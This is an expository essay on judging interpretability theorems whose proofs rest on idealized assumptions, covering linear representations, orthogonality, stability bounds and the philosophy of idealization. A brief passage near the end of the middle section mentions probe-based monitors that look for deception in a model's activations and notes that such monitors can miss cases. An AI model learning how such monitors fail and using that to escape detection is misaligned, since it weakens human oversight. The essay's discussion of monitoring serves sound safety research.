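# Judging interpretability claims whose proofs rest on idealized assumptions

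## Geometric claims about neural networks and the assumptions their proofs need

Interpretability research studies what happens inside a neural network between input and output. Many of its findings are geometric, meaning they describe where a network places its inputs in a high-dimensional space. For example, French and English texts may fall on opposite sides of a flat boundary, or the step from "king" to "queen" may point in the same direction as the step from "man" to "woman". Researchers have proved some of these findings under assumptions about the data, such as that two classes of text never mix or that two concepts are unrelated. Real text and images satisfy such assumptions nearly, but not exactly.

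### Activations, directions and probes

For every input, each layer of a network computes a list of numbers called an activation. The activation is a vector, or a point in a space with one dimension for each number. Activations in large language models have thousands of dimensions, but two are enough to explain the terms.

Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) draw such a plane for the concepts "cat" and "happy" in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*. Suppose the concept direction, the vector that stands for a concept, is (1, 0) for "cat" and (0.6, 0.8) for "happy". A text that is about cats to degree 2 and happy to degree 1 then has the activation 2 × (1, 0) + 1 × (0.6, 0.8) = (2.6, 0.8).

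The ordinary inner product of two vectors is the sum of the products of their matching entries. For these two directions it is 0.6, which for vectors of length one means an angle of about 53 degrees. Vectors are orthogonal (at right angles) when their inner product is zero. Because these two are not orthogonal, the inner product of the activation with the "cat" direction is 2.6, although the text is about cats only to degree 2. The extra 0.6 comes from "happy", and Garg and colleagues call it interference.

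A linear probe can avoid this error. A probe is a linear function, which researchers usually fit to labelled examples, that estimates a concept from an activation. The probe vector (1, −0.75) is orthogonal to "happy", and its inner product with the activation is 2.6 − 0.6 = 2, the right answer. For "happy", the probe vector (0, 1.25) gives 1, which is also right. The vector that recovers a concept therefore need not point the same way as the vector that represents it. Exact recovery requires each probe vector to be orthogonal to the directions of the other concepts, but the concept directions need not be orthogonal to one another.

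Angles also depend on the choice of coordinates. If we redraw the plane on slanted axes so that "cat" becomes (1, 0) and "happy" becomes (0, 1), and adjust the probes to match, every reading stays the same but the angle changes from 53 to 90 degrees. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023) show in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* that the same is true of a language model's last layer. The vectors for contexts can be transformed without changing any next-word probability, as long as the vectors for words are transformed to compensate. Training therefore does not determine a unique set of angles. A claim that two directions are orthogonal is incomplete unless it specifies an inner product, such as the causal inner product that Park and colleagues propose.

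A concept that needs more than one direction occupies a subspace, which is a line or plane through the origin, or a higher-dimensional counterpart. Yao, Li and Liu (2026) point out in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* that an invertible linear transformation can change angles and lengths but preserves the dimension of a subspace and the way subspaces intersect.

### The linear representation hypothesis

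The linear representation hypothesis is the claim that networks represent concepts as directions, so that linear operations can read a concept off or change it. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, write it as

h(x) ≈ ρ₁(x)w₁ + ρ₂(x)w₂ + … ,

where h(x) is the activation for input x, each ρ is a property of the input (such as "is written in French") and each w is the direction for that property. Much hangs on the "approximately equal" sign, and the formula sets no limit on the error.

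Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, counted 612 papers that used the phrase "linear representation hypothesis" by December 2025, 447 of them from that year, and found that many invoke the hypothesis without testing it. The strong version, that networks represent all their concepts as directions, is false. GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B, for example, arrange the days of the week in a circle, which requires a plane rather than a single direction. The weak version, that networks represent some concepts as directions, is almost impossible to refute, because a defender can always reply that a concept that fails the test is not one of them. Lee and colleagues propose a testable replacement. For a given model, layer, concept, dataset and tolerance ε, the concept is linearly represented if some linear function of the activation (plus a constant) predicts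 it with an average loss of at most ε.

The exact choice of concept can determine whether a linear probe succeeds. Lee and colleagues describe a network trained on moves in the board game Othello. Linear probes classified stones as black or white with only 62 to 75 percent accuracy, but as "mine" or "yours" with 99 percent. Even an accurate probe does not show that the network uses the information, which has to be tested by intervening on the activations.

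Theorems in this area tend to share a form: if assumption A holds exactly, the representation has geometry C. Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026), in *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, supply a clear case. Take images that vary in several concepts (shape, colour, size), each with two values. Assumption A is a set of demands on linear classifiers trained on the activations:

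- every combination of values has a region of the space in which the classifiers assign that combination;
- classifiers that have seen only a permitted subset of the combinations get all the others right;
- retraining on a different permitted subset leaves every predicted probability unchanged, which Uselis and colleagues call stability.

Geometry C then follows for classifiers trained by gradient descent with logistic loss. Each activation is exactly a sum of one vector per concept, and the step from red to blue is orthogonal to the step from square to circle under the ordinary inner product.

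The proof uses the known result that when a flat boundary can separate two classes without error, gradient descent tends towards the boundary with the widest gap on either side. Stability implies that every training point lies at the edge of that gap, so changing the colour always moves the activation by the same step, perpendicular to the colour boundary, whatever the shape. Changing the shape must not change the colour classifier's output, so that step is parallel to the colour boundary and orthogonal to the colour step. The known result applies only if the separation is exact. If a single red image lies among the blue ones, no flat boundary is error-free, so there is no widest gap and the proof does not work as written.

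### Four assumptions that recur

Two classes of points are linearly separable if some hyperplane (a line in two dimensions, a plane in three) divides them without error. For finite classes, *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses the equivalent condition that the convex hulls of the two classes do not meet. In two dimensions, the convex hull is the area inside a rubber band stretched around the points. If each text is a point whose coordinates are its letter counts, texts wholly in Cyrillic letters are linearly separable from texts wholly in Latin letters. English and French texts are only nearly separable, whatever coordinates are used, because a one-word text such as "Table" or "Menu" belongs to both classes.

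Causal separability is a property of two concepts, and its definition doesn't involve a network or a set of points. Park and colleagues call two concepts causally separable if every combination of their values is well defined, so that each can vary without the other. English→French and male→female are causally separable because "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover all four combinations. English→French and English→Russian are not, because a word can't be changed from English to both French and Russian at once. Language and capitalization are almost causally separable. English has both "house" and "House", but German nouns are always capitalized, so "haus" is a misspelling. Park and colleagues found that the direction for capitalization was not quite orthogonal to most of their language directions, and they suggest these spelling rules as a possible reason.

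Neither sense of "separable" implies the other. French and Russian texts are linearly separable by their alphabets, but English→French and English→Russian are not causally separable. Male→female and English→French are causally separable, even if a particular network mixes its activations for texts about men with those for texts about women.

Two concepts are statistically independent in a body of text if the value of one leaves the probabilities of the other unchanged. Language and topic are independent by construction in a corpus that contains every document once in English and once in French, but not necessarily in an ordinary corpus. Suppose half the texts in an ordinary corpus are French and a fifth are about food. Independence requires a tenth of the texts to be both. If the real share is 12 percent, there is a small correlation of 0.1. Language and topic are still causally separable,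 because anyone can write about food in either language.

One of Park and colleagues' theorems assumes that causally separable concepts are independent for words drawn uniformly from the vocabulary, though zero correlation would be enough. They note that these concepts may well be correlated in natural text. If French text were disproportionately about men, for example, a probe for French could pick up some information about gender, and its direction would then represent a mixture of the two.

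Two things are conditionally independent if, once a third is known, neither carries any information about the other. Suppose a mail program looks up the customer's language, then picks a greeting and a closing at random from separate lists for that language. Across all the letters, the greeting and closing are correlated, because "Guten Tag" never appears with "Yours sincerely". Given the language, they are exactly independent. In letters written by people, they are only approximately so, because even among German letters a stiff greeting makes a stiff closing more likely. *Transformers learn factored representations* (Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to hidden processes that jointly produce a text and evolve separately given the observed word. Under this condition, a network can track each process in its own orthogonal subspace without losing predictive information.

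Independence and conditional independence do not imply each other. The letters are an example of conditional independence without independence. The reverse can happen at a magazine that prints only pieces that are short or funny. Length and humour may be independent among the submissions, but every long piece that gets printed is funny.

### How data depart from the ideal

A "slight violation" can mean several things, including overlap between classes of points. A simple measure of overlap is the share of points on the wrong side of the best hyperplane, which can be tiny. Zhang and colleagues separated an image model's activations for photographs of tench, a freshwater fish, from those for nine other classes with an error of about 0.00001 on the data they fitted. In the language model Gemma-2-2B, a linear probe identified the first letter of a word or word fragment with an accuracy of 0.958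 on new examples. The remaining 4 percent combines real overlap between the classes with error from the probe's imperfect fit.

Correlation between concepts is a property of the data and exists before any network is trained. Concepts can be correlated and still be perfectly linearly separable. For example, French and English texts could lie far apart even if every French text were about food. More examples from the same source reduce the error in an estimated direction, but they do not remove the correlation.

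Overlap of subspaces, by contrast, is a fact about the network. Two concepts may each have their own plane, and the planes may share a line, or meet only at the origin but at an angle of less than 90 degrees. In the theorem of Uselis and colleagues, orthogonality is part of the conclusion, so an overlap is a departure from the conclusion (C), not from the assumptions (A).

Another departure from the ideal is noise, the scatter of individual points around their ideal positions. Park and colleagues found that the steps from "king" to "queen", from "man" to "woman", and between similar pairs share a direction only approximately. Noise doesn't change the relations between concepts, but enough of it will make two neighbouring classes overlap.

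Feature directions in a language model cannot all be orthogonal, because a space of d dimensions has room for only d mutually orthogonal directions and the model presumably needs far more features than that. Features here are concepts in a broad sense, including those without a human name. Storing more features than there are dimensions is called superposition, and it works if few features are active at a time. Garg and colleagues prove that when at most k of m features are active, a number of dimensions proportional to k² log m is enough for linear probes to recover every feature with small error. For a fixed k, the number of features can therefore grow exponentially with the number of dimensions.

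To find the directions, researchers often train a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. It computes a score for each direction, replaces negative scores with zero, and adds up the directions in proportion to their scores. In the basic design, training penalizes both the reconstruction error and the total size of the scores, and the second penalty keeps most scores at zero. The vectors used to compute the scores correspond to the probe vectors in the cat example, and those used to rebuild the activation correspond to the concept directions.

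Theories of superposition have mostly assumed that features are uncorrelated and rarely active. Prieto and colleagues trained small networks to compress lists of the words that occur together in Wikipedia passages, where "December" tends to appear with "Christmas". The standard account predicts that features will spread out to keep interference low. When compression was strong, or when training penalized large weights, the correlations instead made related words cluster, and the months formed a circle. The interference between related words was useful because "December" helped the network reconstruct "Christmas".

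Uselis and colleagues regard stability as an idealization that may hold only approximately in practice, and they measured how close existing image models come to the geometry their theorem predicts. Sums of one vector per concept explained 0.4 to 0.6 of the variance in the activations, against 0.12 to 0.42 for a random baseline. The steps for different concepts had an average cosine similarity of 0.09 to 0.12, where zero means orthogonal, compared with 0.32 in an untrained network. Strictly, the theorem applies to none of these models, because its stability assumption is false of them, though perhaps nearly true. The predicted geometry is partly present, but it may have arisen for the reason in the proof, for some other reason, or to some extent by chance. This leaves open what the approximate geometry shows, even if the assumption is nearly true.

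## What can be inferred from a theorem whose assumptions are only nearly true

The usual way to apply such a theorem to a real network is an argument in four lines:

1. If assumption A holds exactly, the representation has exactly geometry C.
2. In this network and its data, A nearly holds.
3. A small departure from A causes only a small departure from C.
4. Therefore C nearly holds.

The theorem's proof establishes line 1, and measurements can support line 2. Line 3, the stability premise, needs separate support because the theorem covers only the case where A holds exactly. The theorem is compatible with C degrading slowly as the departure from A grows, and also with C collapsing as soon as one data point breaks the rule.

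The stability premise is easy to take for granted. In *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology*, the biologist Richard Levins (1966) described colleagues who worked with general but unrealistic equations and expected that "small deviations from realism result in small deviations in the conclusions" and that many of their errors would cancel.

### An example with numbers

One example is the claim that independent concepts get orthogonal directions. Suppose a language model has orthogonal unit vectors a for French and b for "about men". The model adds a to the activation for a French text and subtracts it for an English text. It also adds b for a text about men and subtracts it for a text about women. Half the texts are French, and half are about men. A researcher who doesn't know a and b estimates the direction for French by subtracting the average activation of the English texts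 from that of the French texts and halving the result.

If language and gender are independent, both averages include the same proportion of men and women, so the estimate is exactly a. By the same reasoning, the estimate for "about men" is exactly b, so the two estimated directions are orthogonal.

Now suppose the two concepts have a correlation of r. The averages no longer balance, so the estimates become a + rb and b + ra, and the cosine of the angle between them is 2r/(1 + r²). With a correlation of 0.1, when 55 percent of the French texts and 45 percent of the English ones are about men, the cosine is 0.198 and the angle is 79 degrees. With a correlation of 0.5, the cosine is 0.8 and the angle is 37 degrees.

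This formula supplies the stability premise for the example, since the cosine is never more than twice the correlation. A theorem is called stable if its conclusion changes only a little when the data violate its assumptions a little, as measured by a stated distance. Finding the factor of two took a second calculation, because it cannot be derived from the result for independent concepts. The size of the factor matters, since with a factor of 2,000 a correlation of 0.1 would be compatible with any angle. Mathematicians have proved stability for some theorems about representations, and for others they have proved that a tiny violation can overturn the conclusion.

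The stated distance matters because a system can be close to the ideal by one measure and far from it by another. *Approximation and Idealization* (Norton, 2012) gives a geometric example. An infinitely long cylinder of radius 1 has two units of surface for every unit of volume. A capsule (a cylinder with rounded ends) approaches this ratio as it gets longer, reaching 2.01 when its straight part is 100 units long. A sphere stretched into a longer and longer ellipsoid also comes to resemble the cylinder, but its ratio approaches 3π/4, or about 2.36. The rounded ends become a negligible part of a long capsule, whereas the ellipsoid tapers along its whole length. Halfway from its centre to its tip, its radius is 0.87, however long it is. Similarly, language and gender might be almost uncorrelated across a whole corpus but strongly correlated in its sports pages.

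Without the stability premise, a failed prediction is as uninformative as a successful one. If the measured directions are far from orthogonal, a defender can reply that the concepts were never exactly independent, so the theorem did not apply. But under the formula, a correlation of 0.1 implies a cosine of about 0.2, so a measured cosine of 0.6 would show that something in the account besides the independence assumption is wrong.

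### From the geometry back to the assumption

A theorem that A implies C doesn't show that C implies A, because something other than A could also lead to C. So even if two directions are nearly orthogonal, the theorem doesn't show that the concepts are nearly independent, or that the network learned them in the way the proof describes.

In the example, two large errors can cancel. Suppose the correlation is 0.5 and the model's own vectors a and b have a cosine of −0.8. The estimates a + 0.5b and b + 0.5a are then exactly orthogonal, although the concepts are far from independent and the model's vectors are far from orthogonal. An inner product chosen to suit the data can also make the estimates orthogonal or nearly so. Chance can too, because two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of only about 0.016 in size.

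The philosopher Ronald Laymon (1989) describes the same difficulty in experimental science. When a prediction fits within experimental error, the theory may be true and its idealizations may happen to cancel out, or a false theory and false idealizations may happen to combine to give an accurate prediction. Levins met a version of this difficulty in ecology. In his models, a species evolves a broader niche (the range of conditions it can exploit) when its environment is more uncertain, and that uncertainty can come from changes over time, patchy habitats, the productivity of the habitat or the way the species hunts. An ecologist who sees a broad niche therefore can't tell which of these caused it.

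How strongly the geometry supports the assumption depends on how often the same geometry appears when the assumption is false. Suppose 95 percent of nearly independent pairs of concepts have nearly orthogonal directions, but so do 90 percent of strongly correlated pairs. Finding that a pair's directions are nearly orthogonal then multiplies the odds that the concepts are nearly independent by only 1.06. If only 5 percent of strongly correlated pairs had nearly orthogonal directions, the factor would be 19.

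### What it means to assume independence

A statement about orthogonal directions can describe the real network or a fictitious one. Norton calls an inexact description of the real system an approximation. An example is saying that two directions with a cosine of 0.05 are "at right angles". He calls a different system an idealization if some of its properties inexactly describe the real one, whether that different system is real or fictitious. A network trained on text in which the concepts are exactly independent would be an idealization.

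Norton's example is a body falling through a thin medium. Its speed after t seconds is roughly gt, where g is the acceleration due to gravity. This formula is an approximation for the real body, but it is exactly true of an idealization, a body falling in a vacuum. How good the approximation is depends on the question. With a friction coefficient of 0.1 per second, gt is 5 percent too high after one second and 58 percent too high after ten.

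We can always turn an idealization into an approximation by keeping the description and dropping the fictitious system. The reverse sometimes fails because no system fits the description exactly. As a sphere grows, the ratio of its surface area to its volume approaches zero, but there is no infinitely large sphere with a ratio of zero. The orthogonality claim has a similar problem under superposition. A model with 4,096 dimensions may give tens of thousands of independent concepts nearly orthogonal directions, so "any two are orthogonal" may be a fair approximation. But at most 4,096 directions can be mutually orthogonal in that model, so a theorem that requires exact orthogonality for all those concepts assumes a network that cannot exist.

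The assumption of independence is itself open to several readings. The economist Milton Friedman defended unrealistic assumptions on the grounds that more significant theories have more unrealistic ones. Musgrave (1981), in *‘Unreal Assumptions’ in Economic Theory*, replied that Friedman had failed to distinguish three kinds of assumption. For the orthogonality claim, they come out as follows:

- **Negligibility assumption:** the correlations in real text have too little effect on the angles to matter. This is a claim about real models, and it can be tested. In the example it is true for a correlation of 0.1, provided that a cosine of 0.2 doesn't matter.
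- **Domain assumption:** the theorem applies only where the concepts are independent. It may be perfectly correct, but it tells us nothing about a model trained on ordinary text.
- **Heuristic assumption:** independence simplifies the proof, and a later proof may do without it. Until someone finds that proof, nothing follows about real models.

Musgrave conjectured that criticism can turn a negligibility assumption into a domain assumption and then into a merely heuristic one, without anyone noticing. For example, an interpretability researcher might claim that language models give independent concepts orthogonal directions. A critic points out that concepts in real text are correlated, and the researcher answers that the theorem covers only independent ones. When the critic objects that hardly any concepts in real text are independent, the researcher calls the theorem a first step. Both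 answers are reasonable, but the researcher has given up the claim about language models.

An idealized assumption can be read as making different claims, and only some of them can justify using it. Mäki, in *The truth of false idealizations in modeling*, discusses economic models that assume a country has no foreign trade. Taken literally, the assumption is usually false, but it can still be true that trade has a negligible effect on inflation, and this is more likely for the United States than for Finland. The assumption may also make a model easier to solve, but that doesn't show that the model describes any economy.

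Errors that are negligible separately may not be negligible together. According to *Idealized Models, Holistic Distortions, and Universality*, the standard defence of idealized models typically justifies their distortions one at a time. Suppose we tolerate a cosine of up to 0.2 between the estimates. A correlation of 0.1 alone gives a cosine of 0.198, which is within the limit. A cosine of 0.1 between the model's own vectors, a and b, is also acceptable alone. With both at once, the cosine between the estimates is 0.29, which exceeds the limit.

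### Testing whether an idealization is harmless

Laymon (1980), in *Idealization, Explanation, and Confirmation*, proposed a criterion for theories whose assumptions are known to be false. Evidence confirms such a theory if more realistic assumptions lead to more accurate predictions, and counts against it if they don't. Liu, in *Confirming Idealized Theories and Scientific Realism*, states a strict version of this criterion, in which the prediction should move closer to the observed value at every step from the most idealized version of the theory to the least.

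When the data clearly violate a theorem's idealized assumption, perfect agreement with the theorem is a warning sign. The example predicts a cosine of 0 if the concepts are independent, but 0.198 with their true correlation of 0.1. A measured cosine of 0.19 would support the account, because using the true correlation reduces the error from 0.19 to 0.008. If the measured cosine were exactly 0, the more realistic assumption would make the prediction worse, which would count against the account.

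Liu notes that experimenters can also bring real conditions closer to the ideal. A block sliding on a level surface travels further each time we reduce the friction, which supports the law that it would never stop without friction. Someone could likewise train models on texts in which the concepts are less and less correlated. In the example, correlations of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1 should give cosines of 0.69, 0.38 and 0.20. Liu recommends this method when the ideal conditions could exist in principle, and relaxing the assumptions when they couldn't, as with gas molecules that have no size. Concepts could be independent, since a corpus can contain every document in both languages, so both methods are available.

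Improvement of this kind doesn't prove that the theory is right. Laymon himself raised the possibility of ever more realistic theories of phlogiston, a nonexistent substance that chemists once believed burning things released. Wheeler calls the whole approach deeply flawed in *Idealization, scientific realism, and the improvement model of confirmation*. In the example, a cosine that rises with the correlation has at least two possible explanations. The averages may mix the two concepts, as in the formula, or the model's own vectors may point in similar directions, as Prieto and colleagues saw related words cluster in small networks. Estimating the directions again on a balanced set of texts would distinguish these explanations, because balancing removes the mixing but not any similarity between the model's own vectors. Laymon's criterion is more convincing as a test of whether we understand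 the errors than as a proof of the mechanism.

Levins preferred to compare several models that share a biological assumption but simplify different things, and wrote that "our truth is the intersection of independent lies". One of his models has two distinct habitats, another has a continuous range of environments, and a third has a single gene with two variants. In all three, an uncertain environment favours a broader niche, so he called this a robust theorem.

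His example of a fragile theorem is the claim that a higher rate of increase leads to a smaller average population. It follows from the standard growth equation dx/dt = rx(K − x)/K, where x is the population, r its rate of increase and K the number the environment can support. Subtracting a term px for animals lost to predators can reverse the result. In a constant environment, the population then settles at K(1 − p/r), which rises with r.

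Orzack and Sober (1993), in *A Critical Assessment of Levins's The Strategy of Model Building*, objected that robustness analysis tries to confirm a claim without evidence from the world, and works only in unusual circumstances. Levins (1993), in *A Response to Orzack and Sober*, replied that an inference becomes more reliable when several models support it. Weisberg (2006), in *Robustness Analysis*, also defended the method, arguing that robust theorems are confirmed to some degree even without direct evidence.

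If a result follows from a set of core assumptions combined with either simplification S or simplification T, then it doesn't depend on S or on T in particular, but it still depends on at least one of them being true. If both are false, the agreement between the two derivations doesn't by itself establish the result, although it does show that the result wasn't produced by one peculiar simplification.

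Orthogonality has some of this robustness. Park and colleagues, Uselis and colleagues, and Shai and colleagues derive it from different starting points: word probabilities in language models, classifiers that must handle new combinations of concepts, and hidden processes that evolve separately. Their agreement suggests that orthogonality doesn't depend on one particular kind of network or training task, although their conclusions differ in which inner product defines it and in whether a network must use orthogonal directions or merely can. But all three assume that the concepts or processes are exactly separable in some sense, so their agreement isn't evidence about what happens when they are only approximately separable.

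### When an idealized explanation deceives

A similar dispute concerns software meant to explain the decisions of AI systems. LIME, for example, fits a simple linear model to a network's behaviour around a single decision and uses it to work out which features of the input mattered most. Critics object that the linear model works quite differently from the network and sometimes gives a different answer, so they consider its account of the decision a rationalization rather than an explanation.

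Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, answers the objection that a partly false explanation can never be a good one. Fleisher points out that idealized models in science also misrepresent what they describe and still help us understand it. An explanation therefore doesn't have to match the network perfectly or use a similar algorithm. This doesn't show that LIME's explanations are good, and Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, criticizes Fleisher for not addressing whether they are.

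Sullivan compares two models that contain falsehoods. The ideal gas law treats gas particles as if they didn't interact, but at low pressure and high temperature the interactions have almost no effect on the relation between pressure, volume and temperature that the law describes. In 2021 the Dutch health institute RIVM built a model of nitrogen pollution in which nitrogen from roads spread only 5 kilometres, while nitrogen from farms travelled much further. This made the calculation easier but distorted what people wanted to know, because it put too much of the blame on farms. The simplification was later dropped.

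Sullivan tells such cases apart by asking what purpose an explanation serves, what justifies the kind of simplification it uses, whether it passes tests that suit the purpose, and whether its users understand its limits. One possible test is whether the explanation always gives the same output as the original model. Another is to remove the features the explanation treats as irrelevant and check that the decision stays the same. Sullivan cites a comparison in which even the best method of LIME's type agreed with the original model only about 85 percent of the time. Other researchers built models for which such methods failed to show the most important feature. Sullivan concludes that these methods fail as idealizations if their purpose is to identify what caused a decision.

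The orthogonality claim can pass or fail in the same way. Suppose a company tells its customers that it can make a model answer in French without changing how the model treats men and women, because the two directions are orthogonal. The customers care about the effect that the idealization sets to zero. The company should therefore make the change, measure how much it affects the model's treatment of men and women, and tell its customers the result.

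Philosophers also disagree about whether explanations have to be at least approximately true. Potochnik, in *Abandoning Veritism*, argues that false assumptions can help precisely because they are false, since they remove details that would hide an important pattern. Others, such as Michael Strevens, hold that a false assumption helps by showing which factors make no difference.

The disagreement between Strevens and Potochnik matters less than it may seem for the claim that two directions are orthogonal because the concepts are independent. On Strevens's view, we can ignore a correlation between the concepts only if it makes no difference to what we are explaining. In the example, a correlation of 0.1 changes the angle from 90 to 79 degrees, so independence can't explain the exact angle but might explain why the directions are roughly perpendicular. Potochnik could accept the assumption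 of independence even if it were quite far from the truth, as long as it revealed a pattern worth knowing, but also says that a model built on false assumptions should be approximately true. If the directions were 37 degrees apart, neither view would support calling them orthogonal.

### How accurate is accurate enough

Norton remarks that an approximation with a 10 percent error may be good in one context and terrible in another. The choice of ideal system also depends on the purpose. A clay brick is a good stand-in for a wooden block if we want to know how the block stacks, but not if we want to know whether it floats. Levins makes the same point about biology. A model in which natural selection has constant strength was realistic enough to show that weak selection can change a population, but it became unrealistic once biologists asked how a changing environment affects genetic variety.

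The same estimated direction can likewise be good enough for one use but not for another. In the example, a correlation of 0.1 makes the researcher's direction for French a + 0.1b. As a probe, this direction identifies the language perfectly, giving 0.9 or 1.1 for French texts and −0.9 or −1.1 for English ones. It also works for small edits. Adding twice the direction to the activation of an English text about women moves the language from −1 to 1 and the gender only from −1 to −0.8. But if someone adds ten times as much to make sure of getting French, the gender moves from −1 to 1, and the model represents the text as being about men.

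Laymon draws a similar distinction between what scientists and engineers need. A scientist wants to know whether a good fit comes from a true theory or from errors that happen to cancel. An engineer can stop once the fit is good enough for the job, but needs to know how well that fit will carry over to new cases.

An engineer might build a monitor that uses probes to look for signs of deception in a model's activations. It can be a useful extra check even if it misses some problems and nobody fully understands why it works, but each miss would matter far more if the monitor were the main safeguard. Its success wouldn't confirm a theorem about the geometry of representations, since a probe can work well when the directions are not orthogonal. A theorem could help the engineer with new cases. If we knew how much correlation or overlap between classes a monitor could tolerate, we could predict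 whether it would still work on the next model before installing it.

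## Proofs that a conclusion survives small violations

A stability theorem gives an upper limit, or bound, on how far the geometry can depart from the prediction, in terms of how far the assumption is from holding. In the earlier example of French texts and texts about men, the bound on the cosine was twice the correlation.

The factor in such a bound usually depends on other properties of the data, so a theorem can be stable in general and still give no useful guarantee for a particular model. A matrix with two rows is enough to show this.

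### The eigenvalue gap

Suppose a network's activations have two uncorrelated coordinates, with a variance of 2 in the first and 1 in the second. The activations then form an oval cloud whose long axis lies exactly along the first coordinate. Researchers find such axes with principal component analysis, which ranks directions by how much the activations vary along them. The axes are the eigenvectors of the matrix of variances and covariances, meaning the directions that the matrix stretches without turning. The variances along the axes are its eigenvalues, the factors by which it stretches the eigenvectors.

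Now let the two coordinates have a covariance of 0.05. The matrix has 2 and 1 on its diagonal and 0.05 in the other two places. The long axis turns by an angle θ, where

tan 2θ = 2 × 0.05 / (2 − 1) = 0.1,

so θ is about 2.9 degrees. If the second variance is 1.99 instead of 1, the diagonal entries differ by only 0.01. Then tan 2θ is 10, and the axis turns by about 42 degrees. The covariance is the same in both cases, and the correlation is even lower in the second (0.025 compared with 0.035). But the second cloud is almost round, so its long axis is barely defined and a slight tilt in the data moves it a long way.

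The Davis–Kahan theorem, from 1970, extends this to symmetric matrices of any size. Yu, Wang and Samworth (2014), in *A useful variant of the Davis–Kahan theorem for statisticians*, give a version that is easy to apply. Take a matrix M, add a perturbation E, and let θ be the angle between an eigenvector of M and the corresponding eigenvector of M + E. Then

sin θ ≤ 2‖E‖ / δ.

Here ‖E‖ is the size of the perturbation, the most that E can stretch a vector of length one. The eigenvalue gap, δ, is the distance from the eigenvector's eigenvalue to the nearest other eigenvalue of M. The sine of the angle the eigenvector turns is at most twice the size of the perturbation divided by the eigenvalue gap.

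For the first matrix, the bound is 2 × 0.05 / 1 = 0.1, which guarantees a turn of less than 6 degrees. For the second, the bound is 10, which is uninformative because a sine never exceeds 1. The classical version of the theorem drops the factor of two but uses the gap to the eigenvalues of the perturbed matrix. This version limits the turn to 2.9 degrees in the first case and 65 degrees in the second.

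*Spectral Methods for Data Science* (2020) likens the eigenvalue gap to signal strength and the perturbation to noise. We therefore can't judge whether a correlation of 0.03 is small or large without knowing the eigenvalue gap. Tran and Vu (2025) point out in *Davis-Kahan Theorem under a moderate gap condition* that guaranteeing an error of at most 0.01 can require an eigenvalue gap about 157 times the perturbation.

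Such guarantees cover the worst case, and a perturbation can be much less harmful than its size suggests. Adding 0.05 to both diagonal entries of the example matrix is also a perturbation of size 0.05, but it doesn't turn the axis. Tran and Vu prove a bound that depends partly on how strongly the perturbation mixes the leading eigenvectors, and it holds for eigenvalue gaps as small as four times the perturbation's size. A random symmetric matrix with 10,000 rows and entries of variance 1 has a size of about 200, but its mixing effect on two fixed vectors is at most of the order of log 10,000, or about 9. The bound therefore helps with random noise, but it may help less with correlations between concepts, which are systematic and could line up with the leading directions.

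The theorem also covers planes and larger subspaces. If a matrix has the eigenvalues 5, 4.99 and 1, a small change to the matrix can rotate each of its first two eigenvectors a lot, but the plane that contains them is more stable because a gap of 3.99 separates their eigenvalues from the third.

### Why the months form a circle

A protected plane of this kind may explain why language models arrange the months of the year in a circle. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, study the question in word embedding models, which give each word a single vector based on the words that occur near it. Let P_ij be the probability that words i and j occur together, and P_i and P_j their separate frequencies. The statistics that matter form a matrix with the entries

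M_ij = (P_ij − P_iP_j) / ½(P_ij + P_iP_j).

An entry is 0 if the two words occur together as often as chance predicts, positive if they do so more often, and −2 if they never do. Earlier work by some of the same researchers showed that models such as word2vec approximately learn the leading eigenvectors of this matrix, so a question about a trained model can be treated as a question about those eigenvectors.

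The idealized assumption is translation symmetry. How often two months occur together, relative to chance, depends only on the time between them, so April and June have the same entry as September and November. The four seasons show why this produces a circle. Suppose the entries are as follows:

| | Spring | Summer | Autumn | Winter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spring | 1 | 0.2 | −0.4 | 0.2 |
| Summer | 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 | −0.4 |
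| Autumn | −0.4 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 |
| Winter | 0.2 | −0.4 | 0.2 | 1 |

Each row is the row above shifted by one place. The vectors (1, 0, −1, 0) and (0, 1, 0, −1) are both eigenvectors, with eigenvalue 1.4. If we use them as coordinates, the seasons lie on a circle in calendar order, with spring at (1, 0), summer at (0, 1), autumn at (−1, 0) and winter at (0, −1). The other two eigenvectors have smaller eigenvalues. The one that gives every season the same value has eigenvalue 1, and the one that alternates between 1 and −1 has eigenvalue 0.2.

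For the twelve months, the eigenvectors are waves that complete one, two or more cycles a year. The slowest sine and cosine pair traces the circle. Karkada and colleagues prove that slower waves have larger eigenvalues if the association between months fades exponentially with the time between them. In that case, the circle dominates and the faster waves add smaller ripples.

Real text breaks the symmetry, but the effects are usually mild. For the months, counts from Wikipedia closely followed the predicted pattern, except in entries that pair a month with itself. For the years from 1700 to 2020, the theory predicts a smooth open curve. Wikipedia has a great many articles about the two world wars, which breaks the symmetry around those years, and the measured curve has kinks only there.

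The simplest form of the proof also requires that the matrix have no negative eigenvalues, but in the Wikipedia matrix they are about as common as positive ones. The theory still predicted the wavelengths and relative sizes of the waves correctly, though usually not their absolute sizes.

### How other words protect the circle

Karkada and colleagues also removed the direct evidence for the order of the months by setting every matrix entry for a pair of months to 0, the value for chance co-occurrence. They describe this as removing all sentences in which two months occur together, but they did not change the text. Deleting those sentences would have pushed the entries for different months towards −2.

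In a model with 25,000 words and 1,000 dimensions, the months still formed a circle in the right order. The inner products between the months' vectors closely matched the entries that the researchers had erased.

The explanation is a latent variable, a hidden quantity that influences many words. In this case, the variable is the time of year. "Ski" occurs more often with "December" than with "August", and "beach" occurs more often with "August", so the rest of the vocabulary contains enough information to put the months in order.

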